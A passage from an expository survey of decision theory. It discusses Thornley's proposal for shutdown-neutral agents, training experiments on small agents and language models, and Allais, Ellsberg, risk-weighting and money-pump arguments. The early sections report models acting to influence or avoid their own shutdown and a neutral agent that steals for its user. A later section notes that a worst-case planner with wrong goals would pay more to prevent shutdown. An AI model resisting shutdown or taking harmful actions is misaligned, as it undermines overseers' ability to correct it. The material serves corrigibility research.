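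Thornley avoids this by adding the premise that an agent with no preference between some lotteries won't pay to shift probability among them. For example, someone who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream wheel equally wouldn't bribe the seller to rig it. The premise is persuasive for indifference, but the agent with two functions shows that it doesn't hold for every kind of gap. An agent that satisfies both POST and Neutrality has to give up Independence as well as Completeness. Thornley also uses Negative Dominance to extend POST from trajectories to lotteries, so his agents combine the axioms in the same way as Lederman's theory. He thinks designers could train agents to satisfy the extended condition directly, without relying on that part of the derivation.

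### Training neutral agents

The training method rewards an agent for varying the length of its games. The agent plays the same small game many times with no memory of its earlier choices, and each reward is multiplied by λ^(a − (i − 1)/k), where λ is a constant below 1, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length. Suppose there are two lengths and λ is 0.9. On the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 if the agent chose this length both times before, 1 if it did so once, and about 1.11 if it never did. The reward is also divided by the most the agent could have collected in a game of that length, so longer games don't yield higher rewards. Since the agent can't remember its choices, it does best by picking a length at random and then playing as well as it can.

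Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the method on simple agents that collected coins in a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, each with a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length of time before shutdown, to 1, for choosing between two lengths with equal probability. Usefulness was the share of the available coins that an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. With one standard algorithm, agents trained by this method scored 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness, while agents trained only to collect coins scored 0 and 0.67. A second algorithm gave similar results. Cullen, Garland and colleagues suspect that random choice made the agents less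 likely to overfit the training grids.

The June version applied the method to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training questions described a task and offered a good and a bad result for each of two lengths. After training, both models chose almost evenly between the two good results on new tasks. They then answered 500 questions like the one about the speech, in which shutdown was a matter of chance, unlike in the training questions. Qwen's average probability of influencing the shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which influencing it was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

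The averages are more informative, because a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence its shutdown, and a model with Qwen's average would still do so on about three questions in ten if it sampled its answers. On control questions where influencing the shutdown improved the score, Qwen favoured doing so at both lengths, as a neutral agent should, but Llama had become reluctant. In an earlier experiment, Cullen and colleagues asked a smaller Llama model about influencing a human overseer, and training reduced the rate from 91% to 47%. All these tests were multiple-choice questions for small models, so they are weak evidence about agents that take long series of actions and have real ways to avoid shutdown.

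### The price of neutrality

Thornley intends POST as a safeguard in case agents learn the wrong goals, so it will be of little use if it is as hard to instil as the right goals. He expects it to be easier to instil because trainers can observe a trajectory's length directly and reward it accurately, but his team has not yet compared the two.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's own examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It will earn a further $100 if it is still running afterwards, but the chance of shutdown is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works. Stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals, even though stealing earns about $3 on average and working earns about $100. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let its operators shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

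Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to this kind of loss in general. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button and collect 100 in a longer one. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 50.5 coins, but it still gets a perfect usefulness score because it collects every coin available at whichever length it chooses. We can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins to the longer game. Outside such games, a neutral agent can still make long-term investments, so its losses are more limited. But it will forgo any gain that depends on giving something up to stay in operation, as in the speech example, and the theft example shows that the loss can be large.

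Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept this loss. A 2024 theorem of Thornley's implies that agents will interfere with their shutdown button whenever they prefer what happens if nobody presses it, but it assumes that they don't mind the interference itself. Thorstad points out that a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and that an agent that cared about people's wishes would mind disobeying. He also discusses an experiment in which the three most capable of thirteen models avoided an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated this behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen.

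These are good reasons not to expect resistance from an agent that wants to do what people ask. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that don't want to, so its value depends on how likely training is to produce such agents and on how much designers would give up in ordinary performance to protect against them.

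## Independence and the sure-thing principle: the paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg

Lederman gives up Independence so that agents can leave options unranked, and Thornley's shutdownable agents also violate it. Economists had challenged the axiom decades earlier because it forbids some common attitudes to risk that seem sensible.

### Three versions of Independence

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes three versions of the axiom. Each applies to all prospects X, Y and Z and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1:

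- Weak strict-preference version: if X ≻ Y, then the agent does not prefer pY + (1 − p)Z to pX + (1 − p)Z.
- Strong strict-preference version: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Biconditional version, which is the axiom as first stated: X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 50% chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way. We get the second pair of lotteries by mixing each lottery in the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing. Her preference reverses, so she violates even the weak version of independence.

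The strong version also prevents a preference from becoming indifference. Imagine a backup program that prefers every safe plan, meaning one with no risk of losing data, to every risky one, and is otherwise indifferent. If we take a safe plan and a risky plan and mix each of them with the same risky plan, both mixtures are risky, so the program's preference disappears without reversing. The program satisfies the weak version, Completeness and Transitivity. It also satisfies Continuity, which applies only when an agent ranks three options one above another, and this program never does. But it doesn't maximise expected utility, because it considers a 1% risk of losing the data no better than a 99% risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore needs the strong version. Together with the other three axioms, the strong version entails the biconditional one.

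Savage's theorem needs a counterpart that doesn't mention probabilities, the sure-thing principle. For an event E, let f_E h be the act that has the same outcomes as f if E occurs and the same outcomes as h if it doesn't. Then for all acts f, g, h and j:

f_E h ≽ g_E h if and only if f_E j ≽ g_E j.

Suppose someone is choosing between a picnic and a museum for a dry day, and will go to the cinema if it rains. According to the sure-thing principle, if she then decides to stay at home if it rains, her preference between the picnic and the museum shouldn't change. Savage used the name for an informal idea behind both this axiom and another, as Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, but it now usually refers to this axiom alone.

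### Whether one branch can complement another

The direct argument for both rules contrasts lotteries with baskets of goods. A left glove is worth more to someone who also has the right one, so we can't value the things in a basket one at a time. But if a coin toss gives her a left glove on heads and a right one on tails, she will never have both, so what she would have got on tails can't make the left glove more useful. She should therefore judge each branch separately, and a branch that two lotteries share should not affect her preference between them. The economist Paul Samuelson defended Independence on these grounds in 1952.

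It's true that she can't use prizes from different branches together, but she has to choose before she knows which branch will happen, and at that point she may care about features of the whole lottery, such as its worst possible result. The philosopher Lara Buchak has given the fullest defence of caring about such features. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012), she argues that choosing the means to one's ends takes three judgements: how much one values each end, how likely each act is to achieve it, and how far one will risk something worse for a chance of something better. On her view, expected utility theory leaves the first two judgements to the agent but wrongly imposes a single answer to the third.

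### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to Independence in 1953. A draw from 100 tickets settles four gambles:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a fortune and B might leave them with nothing. Many of them also prefer C to D. They will probably win nothing either way, so they accept a 90% chance of nothing instead of 89% to try for $5 million.

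No utility function fits both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If C has a higher expected utility than D, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

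0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so we can't explain the choices by supposing that extra millions are worth little to people.

The choices break the sure-thing principle, as the table shows. A and B give the same prize on tickets 1–89, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to D, and B to C. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer D to C. The choices also break the biconditional version of Independence. Whether they break the weaker versions depends on how the person compares a sure million with a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. If she prefers one to the other, adding one of the two shared branches reverses her preference. If she is indifferent between them, only the biconditional version rules out her choices.

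Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was making a claim about how a rational person may choose, not only about how real people do. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, describes a 1968 experiment by Kenneth MacCrimmon that bears on both. MacCrimmon asked people to make the choices and then pick the more logical of two prepared arguments, one based on the sure-thing principle and the other on the safety of A. About 40% made Allais's choices, but 80% picked the safety argument. In a second experiment, which described the options more qualitatively, about 40% again made Allais's choices, but only 50% picked the safety argument. So the safety argument appeals even to some people who don't act on it, although its appeal depends on how the options are described.

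### Risk-weighted utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having no coffee. Expected utility theory has to represent both by giving the second cup a lower utility than the first, which misdescribes the person who would enjoy them equally. Buchak's theory represents the difference by adding a function for attitudes to risk.

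We can calculate expected utility by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak changes the multiplier. If the outcomes from worst to best have utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

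The risk function r rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, so the agent is cautious.

Suppose that r(p) = p² and that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The worst outcome of gamble B has a utility of 0. Its 99% chance of at least $1 million adds 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801, and its 10% chance of the further step to $5 million adds 0.10² × 1 = 0.01. The gamble's value is 0.9901, just below the sure million's value of 1.

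| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

The chance that two independent draws both reach some level is the square of the chance that one does. So this agent, who squares these chances, values a lottery at the average utility she would get by drawing twice and keeping the worse result. But she isn't a pessimist, since she still believes that ticket 100 has a 1% chance of being drawn. According to Buchak, the risk function reflects how she structures her goals, and her beliefs are the same as anyone else's.

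The theory also handles small bets well. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse a toss to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. A risk-weighting agent who values every dollar equally and for whom r(0.5) = 0.47 also refuses the small bet, because −100 + 0.47 × 210 is negative, but she accepts the large one if the prize is more than about $1,128.

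Buchak applies the sure-thing principle only when the order of the events from worst to best is the same for all the acts. Her restricted principle doesn't cover Allais's gambles, because tickets 1–89 are better than ticket 100 in B but worse in D. Buchak proves a representation theorem from weaker axioms of this kind, so her agents' preferences have a definite structure. As the LessWrong post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* argues, rejecting Independence doesn't by itself make an agent inconsistent.

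### A sure million is also a gamble

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that nobody can offer a sure good outcome. Someone who wins a million dollars may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Expected utility theory lets us ignore this and give the million a single average utility, but Buchak's theory doesn't, because merging outcomes can change the value of a gamble. Suppose a gamble has equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², its value is 5/9. If we first merge the two lower outcomes into one, with their own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the value of the whole gamble falls to 4/9.

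Thoma and Weisberg replaced each of Allais's prizes with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on the prize's original utility and with a standard deviation of 0.2. A's value then fell to 0.887 and B's to 0.900, so the theory no longer recommended the "safe" million. B lost less because its prizes were already spread out. They also tried risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ for x from 1 to 10, but none reproduced both of the usual choices.

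Buchak replies that the curve for a million dollars should have a high peak and a long tail of bad results, rather than a bell shape, because the money makes the worst lives much less likely. If $5 million is also only 1.3 times as good as $1 million, some plausible-looking curves again produce the usual choices. But she concedes that such numbers are speculative. Her stronger reply is that people who consider Allais's case take the million at face value, as the thought experiment requires, and their reason for preferring a guaranteed good result makes sense on those terms.

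This protects the reasoning but makes the theory harder to use. Before applying it to a person's choices about money, someone has to describe all the remaining uncertainty in that person's life. In a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) considers it a drawback that the theory makes it hard to value parts of a decision separately.

### Putting regret into the outcome

Many defenders of expected utility accept Allais's choices as reasonable but argue that the outcomes should include regret, which is also the reply to the circular choices of regret theory. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 100 will probably feel terrible, because she gets nothing after passing up a certain million, whereas someone who picks C was expecting to get nothing. Getting nothing can then have a different utility in each case, so Allais's choices no longer contradict expected utility.

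However, the regret may have to be very large. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, B has an expected utility of 1.09 without regret. Regret occurs only 1% of the time, so it must lower utility by more than 9 units to bring B below A, making it more than nine times as bad as $1 million is good. Even if $5 million has a utility of only 1.3, regret must lower utility by more than 2 units. Ordinary regret is therefore a good explanation only for people who find $5 million barely better than $1 million.

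Another answer to the regret reply is that someone can have Allais's preferences even when regret plays no role. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines someone near the end of her life who makes Allais's choices on behalf of her children. The draw will take place in secret after her death, so nobody will be disappointed. She might still want the safe option in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Schwarz therefore suggests adding to the outcome of B a fact that doesn't depend on feelings, namely that she took an avoidable risk.

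This kind of description works well in a case by Mark Machina, where a mother with one treat would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to Abbie or to Ben. She cares about fairness, so "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat because his mother chose him". If the outcomes were described only by who gets the treat, her preference would violate Independence, which implies that a mixture can't be better than both of the options in it.

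Schwarz admits that such descriptions cause a problem for von Neumann's method of measuring utilities. The method needs lotteries over the outcomes, but no lottery can have "Abbie gets the treat without any chance process" as a prize. The mother can hardly have preferences about impossible lotteries, so the theorem no longer applies to her. If we redescribe the outcomes, we can keep the rule of maximising expected utility, but we lose one of the main arguments for it.

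Baccelli and Mongin examined this strategy for several paradoxes and concluded that it fails for Allais's. Schwarz would still rather keep the simple rule and restrict the utility function, and he notes that Richard Pettigrew has rewritten Buchak's model in this way. Buchak maintains that expected utility theory can't capture her agents' preferences. Gustafsson's rule for distinguishing outcomes doesn't settle the disagreement, because applying it depends on whether rationality requires indifference to avoidable risk, which is what the two sides dispute.

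### Ellsberg's urn

Unlike Allais's case, the one Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961 involves unknown odds. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

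Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. They choose the bets whose chances of winning they know, which are one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds, and the chance of red or yellow anything from one third to one.

No single assignment of probabilities fits these preferences. If an expected-utility maximiser who likes money prefers red to black, then P(red) > P(black). If she prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, then P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) gives P(black) > P(red). The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because changing the payoff on yellow from nothing to $100 in both bets reverses the preference.

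### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory in 1989 that permits Ellsberg's choices. The agent has a set Q of probability distributions instead of a single one. She calculates the expected utility of an act f on each distribution and values the act at the lowest result:

V(f) = min over p in Q of Σ p(s)u(f(s)),

where s ranges over the states of the world. She then picks the act with the highest value. For Ellsberg's urn, Q contains every distribution that gives red a probability of one third. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, the bet on red is worth 1/3. The bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. The bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow ones, and the bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3.

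Under this rule, the branches of a lottery can complement each other in a way that Samuelson's argument doesn't account for. Bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0. But suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and bets on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. If there are b black balls, her chance of winning is ½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90, which is one third whatever b is. She will hold only one of the bets, but fewer black balls means more yellow ones, so the mixture protects her against her ignorance of the urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require Independence only for mixtures with acts that have the same outcome in every state, since those can't provide this protection.

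Evidence can support the same estimate more or less firmly, which is the reason for using a set. In an example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, a gambler knows that the players in one tennis match are evenly matched, and knows nothing about the players in another. She has no more reason to back one player than the other in either match, but it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first match.

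The rule is very pessimistic. An agent who follows it would rather win one dollar on red than a million dollars on black. A milder rule averages the expected utility on her best estimate, with weight w, and the worst expected utility, with weight 1 − w. If her best estimate is that black and yellow are equally likely, the bet on black is worth w/3 and the bet on red or yellow is worth (1 + w)/3. She makes Ellsberg's choices whenever w is below 1, so they don't require extreme pessimism. She could also keep the set of probabilities and leave the bets unranked, which would violate Completeness instead. But such rules only permit Ellsberg's choices and don't explain why they are so common.

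The reply about regret is more plausible here than in Allais's case. Suppose losing a bet with unknown odds feels worse than losing one with known odds, by an amount d. With equal chances for the three colours, the bet on black is then worth 1/3 − 2d/3, and the bet on red or yellow is worth 2/3 − d/3. Any positive d produces Ellsberg's choices. Baccelli and Mongin also find that redescription comes close to working for Ellsberg's case, although they think it should cover the whole decision problem, not only the outcomes.

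But someone could make the same choices when the prize goes to a stranger and she will never learn the result of the draw. She might give the state of the evidence as her reason, and a program with no feelings could follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for the same reason. Gustafsson nevertheless considers both Allais's and Ellsberg's choices irrational, because of a money pump that requires several choices in a row.

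### Caution in artificial agents

Suppose a program chooses how to repair a power grid. Long records show that the standard method fails 1% of the time. The program's best estimate for a new method is 0.8%, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 0% to 5%. An expected-utility maximiser uses the new method everywhere. A worst-case planner compares 1% with 5% and keeps the standard one. Its designer may well want this, especially if the program's estimates have often been overconfident. But the planner also won't test the new method on a few repairs, because if the failure rate is 5%, the trial only adds failures. Under the milder rule, the program would switch only if its best estimate had a weight above about 95%.

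A designer who uses risk-weighting has to decide what counts as one gamble. An agent with r(p) = p² that values every dollar equally might be offered 100 independent coin tosses, each of which loses $100 or wins $200. If it considers the tosses one at a time, each is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so it refuses them all. If it considers them together, their total has a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500, so the series is worth about $4,150 and it accepts them all. This makes Thoma and Weisberg's objection a practical problem for a system that makes thousands of small decisions.

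A designer may also want the worst outcome to take priority over all others. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, extends Buchak's formula so that the worst outcome can have infinite weight. An agent using this extension still prefers a lottery that improves some other outcome and makes none worse, whereas an agent that compares only the worst outcomes would be indifferent.

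Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, uses the worst-case rule to address a more basic problem, which is that an agent's models of its environment may all be false. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of models and gives more probability to those that predict well. Proofs that it will learn to act well usually assume that one of the models is true, but the real world contains the agent itself and much else too complex for it to model fully. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy began publishing with Alexander Appel in 2020, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

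Suppose an agent has to predict a series of ones and zeros. It scores 1 for a correct guess, −2 for a wrong guess and 0 for passing. Every second digit is a one, and 60% of the others are ones. A Bayesian agent knows that every second digit is a one but has only two models of the others. One model gives each of them a 90% chance of being a one, and the other gives each a 10% chance. Because most of these digits are ones, the agent becomes almost certain of the 90% model. It therefore expects to average 0.7 points on them by guessing "one", but it actually averages 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

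An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis that every second digit is a one and the others could be anything. It guesses the regular digits and passes on the others, which guarantees an average of half a point per digit as long as every second digit is in fact a one. If 90% of the irregular digits had also been ones, guessing one for each of them would have earned an average of 0.7 points more per irregular digit than passing. Kosoy's agents can reduce such losses by dividing ordinary probability among several hypotheses, some more detailed than others, and learning which ones fit.

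When an infra-Bayesian agent learns something new, it has to keep track of how well its policy would have done in the branches that didn't happen, because those results can affect which policy has the best worst case overall. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the sure-thing principle, so it can forget those branches.

An agent that plans for the worst case protects whatever it values, which may not be what its designers value. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal will achieve nothing if its operators shut it down. It puts the chance of a shutdown between 0% and 10%, with a best estimate of 3%. To rule out a shutdown, an expected-utility maximiser would sacrifice up to 3% of what it would achieve if left running, but a worst-case planner would sacrifice up to 10%.

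## Independence in a sequence of choices

Gustafsson's case against Allais's and Ellsberg's choices builds on a simpler money pump, which works on anyone who violates the weak version of Independence. For example, a woman violates it if she prefers $1 million for certain (X) to a 50% chance of $3 million (Y), but reverses her preference when each option has a one-in-three chance of being replaced by nothing (Z). In symbols, X ≻ Y, but ⅔Y + ⅓Z ≻ ⅔X + ⅓Z.

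Suppose she holds a ticket for ⅔Y + ⅓Z. Someone will roll a die, and she gets nothing if it lands on 5 or 6 and the 50% chance of $3 million otherwise. Before the roll, an exploiter offers to leave her alone for a dollar. If she refuses and the die lands on 1 to 4, he will offer her $1 million in exchange for her chance of $3 million. She knows all this in advance and has three possible plans:

| Plan | Result |
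|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | One-in-three chance of $3 million |
| Pay the dollar | One-in-three chance of $3 million, minus $1 |
| Refuse to pay, then swap if the die allows it | Two-in-three chance of $1 million |

She ranks the plans in that order. But she can't count on herself to carry out the first one, because after a lucky roll she will have a direct choice between X and Y, and she prefers X. Refusing to pay would therefore lead to the third result, so she pays. Whatever the outcome of the draws, she is a dollar poorer than if she had refused both offers.

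*Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Independence Money Pump. It uses the same premises as the Upfront Money Pump and needs neither Completeness nor Transitivity. In both arguments, decision-tree separability requires the agent to disregard offers she has turned down, but here it also requires her to disregard a chance event that could have left her with nothing. People usually reject Independence because they think such risks matter, so they have a reason to reject separability that someone with circular preferences lacks.

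### From reversal to indifference

The strong version of Independence also rules out the backup program, which prefers safe plans to risky ones but is indifferent once both are mixed with a risky plan. Suppose a variant of the program prefers the cheaper of two plans if both are safe or both are risky. It prefers a free safe plan to a free risky one, but is indifferent between them once we mix each half and half with another free risky plan.

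We can turn this indifference into a reversal by charging $1 for the safe plan. The program still prefers the safe plan on its own. But in the mixture, the charge costs 50 cents on average and the result is risky anyway, so the program prefers the mixture without the safe plan. An exploiter can therefore collect 10 cents for agreeing not to offer the program the safe plan later.

This step assumes that making one branch of a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse, and it uses Transitivity to combine that assumption with the indifference. Gustafsson also needs Completeness to rule out a preferential gap between the two mixtures. His case for the version of Independence that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires is therefore no stronger than his case against gaps. The biconditional version also needs the premise that an agent always prefers an option to a souring of it.

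The original backup program is an exception because its preferences ignore cost. It violates the assumption that an agent who prefers one option to another also prefers some slightly worse version of the first option to the second.

### A pump for Allais's and Ellsberg's choices

The Independence Money Pump doesn't work on someone with Allais's preferences if she is indifferent between a sure $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million, but Gustafsson's Constant-Outcomes Money Pump still does. She prefers gamble A (the sure $1 million) to B, and C (a 10% chance of $5 million) to D (an 11% chance of $1 million). Suppose she would pay $2 in each case for the gamble she prefers.

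She holds a ticket that gives her D if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. The exploiter offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he waits for the coin to land and then offers to swap her D for C, or her B for A, for $2. She would accept either swap, so refusing would give her an even chance of C or A, minus $2. But her ticket already gives her the same overall chances as an even chance of C or A: a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. She therefore pays $1 to avoid paying $2 for chances she already has.

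The scheme also works with Ellsberg's urn. Her ticket is now a bet on black if the coin lands heads and a bet on red or yellow if it lands tails. Whatever colour comes up, the ticket wins on exactly one side of the coin, so she has a 50% chance of $100 whatever the mix of balls. Once the coin has landed, her chance depends on the unknown mix. After heads, she would pay $2 to exchange her bet on black for a bet on red. After tails, she would pay $2 to exchange her bet on red or yellow for a bet on black or yellow. The exchanges would again leave her with a 50% chance overall, so she pays $1 to avoid them.

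The added premise is that subtracting a payment from every prize in a lottery, while keeping the chances the same, makes the lottery worse. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts an even stronger principle, although she defends Allais's choices. Anyone who wants to keep these preferences and avoid the loss therefore has to reconsider separability.

### Hammond's two trees

Peter Hammond derived Independence in 1988 without an exploiter. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, sets out the premises:

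- Consequentialism: if two decision trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- Consistency: what is acceptable at a choice point doesn't depend on how the agent got there.
- Unrestricted domain: the agent has a rule for every finite decision tree.

The woman could face either of two decision trees. In the first, she chooses between ⅔X + ⅓Z and ⅔Y + ⅓Z before anyone rolls the die. In the second, she waits for the roll and, if it is lucky, chooses between X and Y. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so by consequentialism she should end up with the same one in each. By consistency, her choice after the roll should match the choice she would make between X and Y without a die. So she should choose X over Y if and only if she would choose ⅔X + ⅓Z over ⅔Y + ⅓Z, as Independence requires.

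To keep her preferences, she must reject one of the first two premises. If she chooses X after the roll, she gets different results from the two trees, which violates consequentialism. If she chooses Y after the roll, she violates consistency.

Hammond's premises also imply Completeness, but partly because of how he sets up the problem. His rule must always accept at least one option, and if it accepts both options in a pair, he counts them as equally good. But an agent who found the options incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way, as discussed under Grilo's post. A preferential gap differs from indifference in that slightly improving one option need not make the agent prefer it, and Transitivity then rules this out. However, the derivation of Transitivity relies on consistency, and an agent that never takes anything worse than what it has turned down violates consistency.

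*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret. Hammond asks which preferences let us explain an agent's behaviour in every finite decision tree as avoiding results that she could have predicted she would regret. He proves that preferences pass this test only if they satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and a form of the sure-thing principle.

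To illustrate this kind of regret, Hammond borrows an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trivial. Then he realises that he would never spend that much on a radio if he already owned the car. The woman with the ticket can deny that she is making a similar mistake. The man has no reason to value the radio differently in the two situations, but she thinks she has reason to accept an added risk of ending up with nothing only when she can't rule out that outcome anyway.

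### Paying not to know

Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that agents who violate Independence may also avoid free information. Suppose the woman has to choose between the two tickets, and someone offers to let her see the roll first. If she sees a lucky roll, she will choose the sure million, so looking gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Choosing without looking gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, which she prefers, so she would pay a dollar not to look.

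An expected-utility maximiser never has this reason to avoid information. News can change her choice, but only in ways she would have approved of before hearing it.

Information aversion could be a serious defect in an artificial agent. A program that recommends medical treatments might skip a free test because it predicts that the result would lead it to change a plan it now prefers. But the problem arises only if the agent will abandon its plan after learning the result. If the woman can see a lucky roll and still choose Y, looking does her no harm.

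### Risks already borne

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina defend agents who stick to their plans in this way. On Machina's view, someone who cares about the whole lottery shouldn't treat a risk she has borne as if it had never existed. When the die lands on 4, the woman has just faced a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. That risk was her reason for preferring Y, and she can still count it after it has passed. If we insist that she compare X and Y afresh, we assume the separability between branches that she rejects.

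Machina's example of the mother with one treat makes this attractive. If her coin toss favours Abbie, Ben could point out that his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abbie the treat, and ask her to toss again. She can reasonably refuse, because he has already had his chance. Gustafsson gives the usual reply that fairness is part of the mother's outcomes. It is less clear that this reply helps the woman with the die, since Gustafsson would deny that having survived a risk is worth caring about in itself.

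He distinguishes six accounts of how resolute choice might work and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. Applied to the die, they come to this:

| Approach | What happens after a lucky roll | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She keeps Y although she prefers X | Choosing against one's preference is irrational |
| Revision | She keeps Y because adopting the plan changed her preference | If she had to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, the old ones were irrational |
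| Constraint | She keeps Y because she can no longer swap | People remain able to break their plans |
| Second-order | She keeps Y because she wants to be steadfast | That desire should already be included in her preferences |
| Fine-grained | She prefers Y as planned to X against the plan | A past decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it |
| Conservative | She swaps, because she follows plans only when she doesn't prefer to depart from them | Without a preference for the plan, departing from it isn't irrational |

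The conservative approach protects agents with preferential gaps but not the woman with the die. Gustafsson also objects that revising one's preferences or binding oneself is an extra option at the start, and the exploiter can choose a situation in which that option is missing or very expensive.

One defence of resoluteness is that the woman does better by following her plan than she would have without one, because without a plan she would have paid the dollar. Gustafsson answers that once the die has landed, X has replaced paying the dollar as her alternative to following the plan, and she prefers X.

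### Machines that can bind themselves

The objection to the constraint approach is much weaker for a machine. A person who resolves not to swap can still swap, but a program can delete the code it would need to accept the second offer. The program would still do better to pay the exploiter his dollar if binding itself cost $5. But a program designed to follow policies doesn't have to bind itself when the exploiter appears, so it avoids that extra charge.

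It is also hard to tell whether such a program acts against its preferences. We could describe it as preferring X but choosing Y, or as having preferences that depend on the risks it has faced. It behaves the same way under both descriptions, and it never pays. Gustafsson may be right that the first description makes it irrational, but, as with Thornley's policy, that needn't worry its designers.

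His objection to revision does apply to machines. A program that rewrites its preferences to avoid exploitation may end up satisfying Independence, at least in the situations it foresaw. It would then not be an example of an agent that safely violates the axiom.

The pump therefore works on a machine that calculates the best action at every step from what can still happen, but not on one that chooses a complete policy at the start and carries it out. For human beings, the dispute is about whether a risk that has passed can be a reason for choosing Y. Gustafsson's argument gives little reason to change their minds to people who believe that it can be, because the argument assumes separability, which already rules this out.

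### Updateless agents

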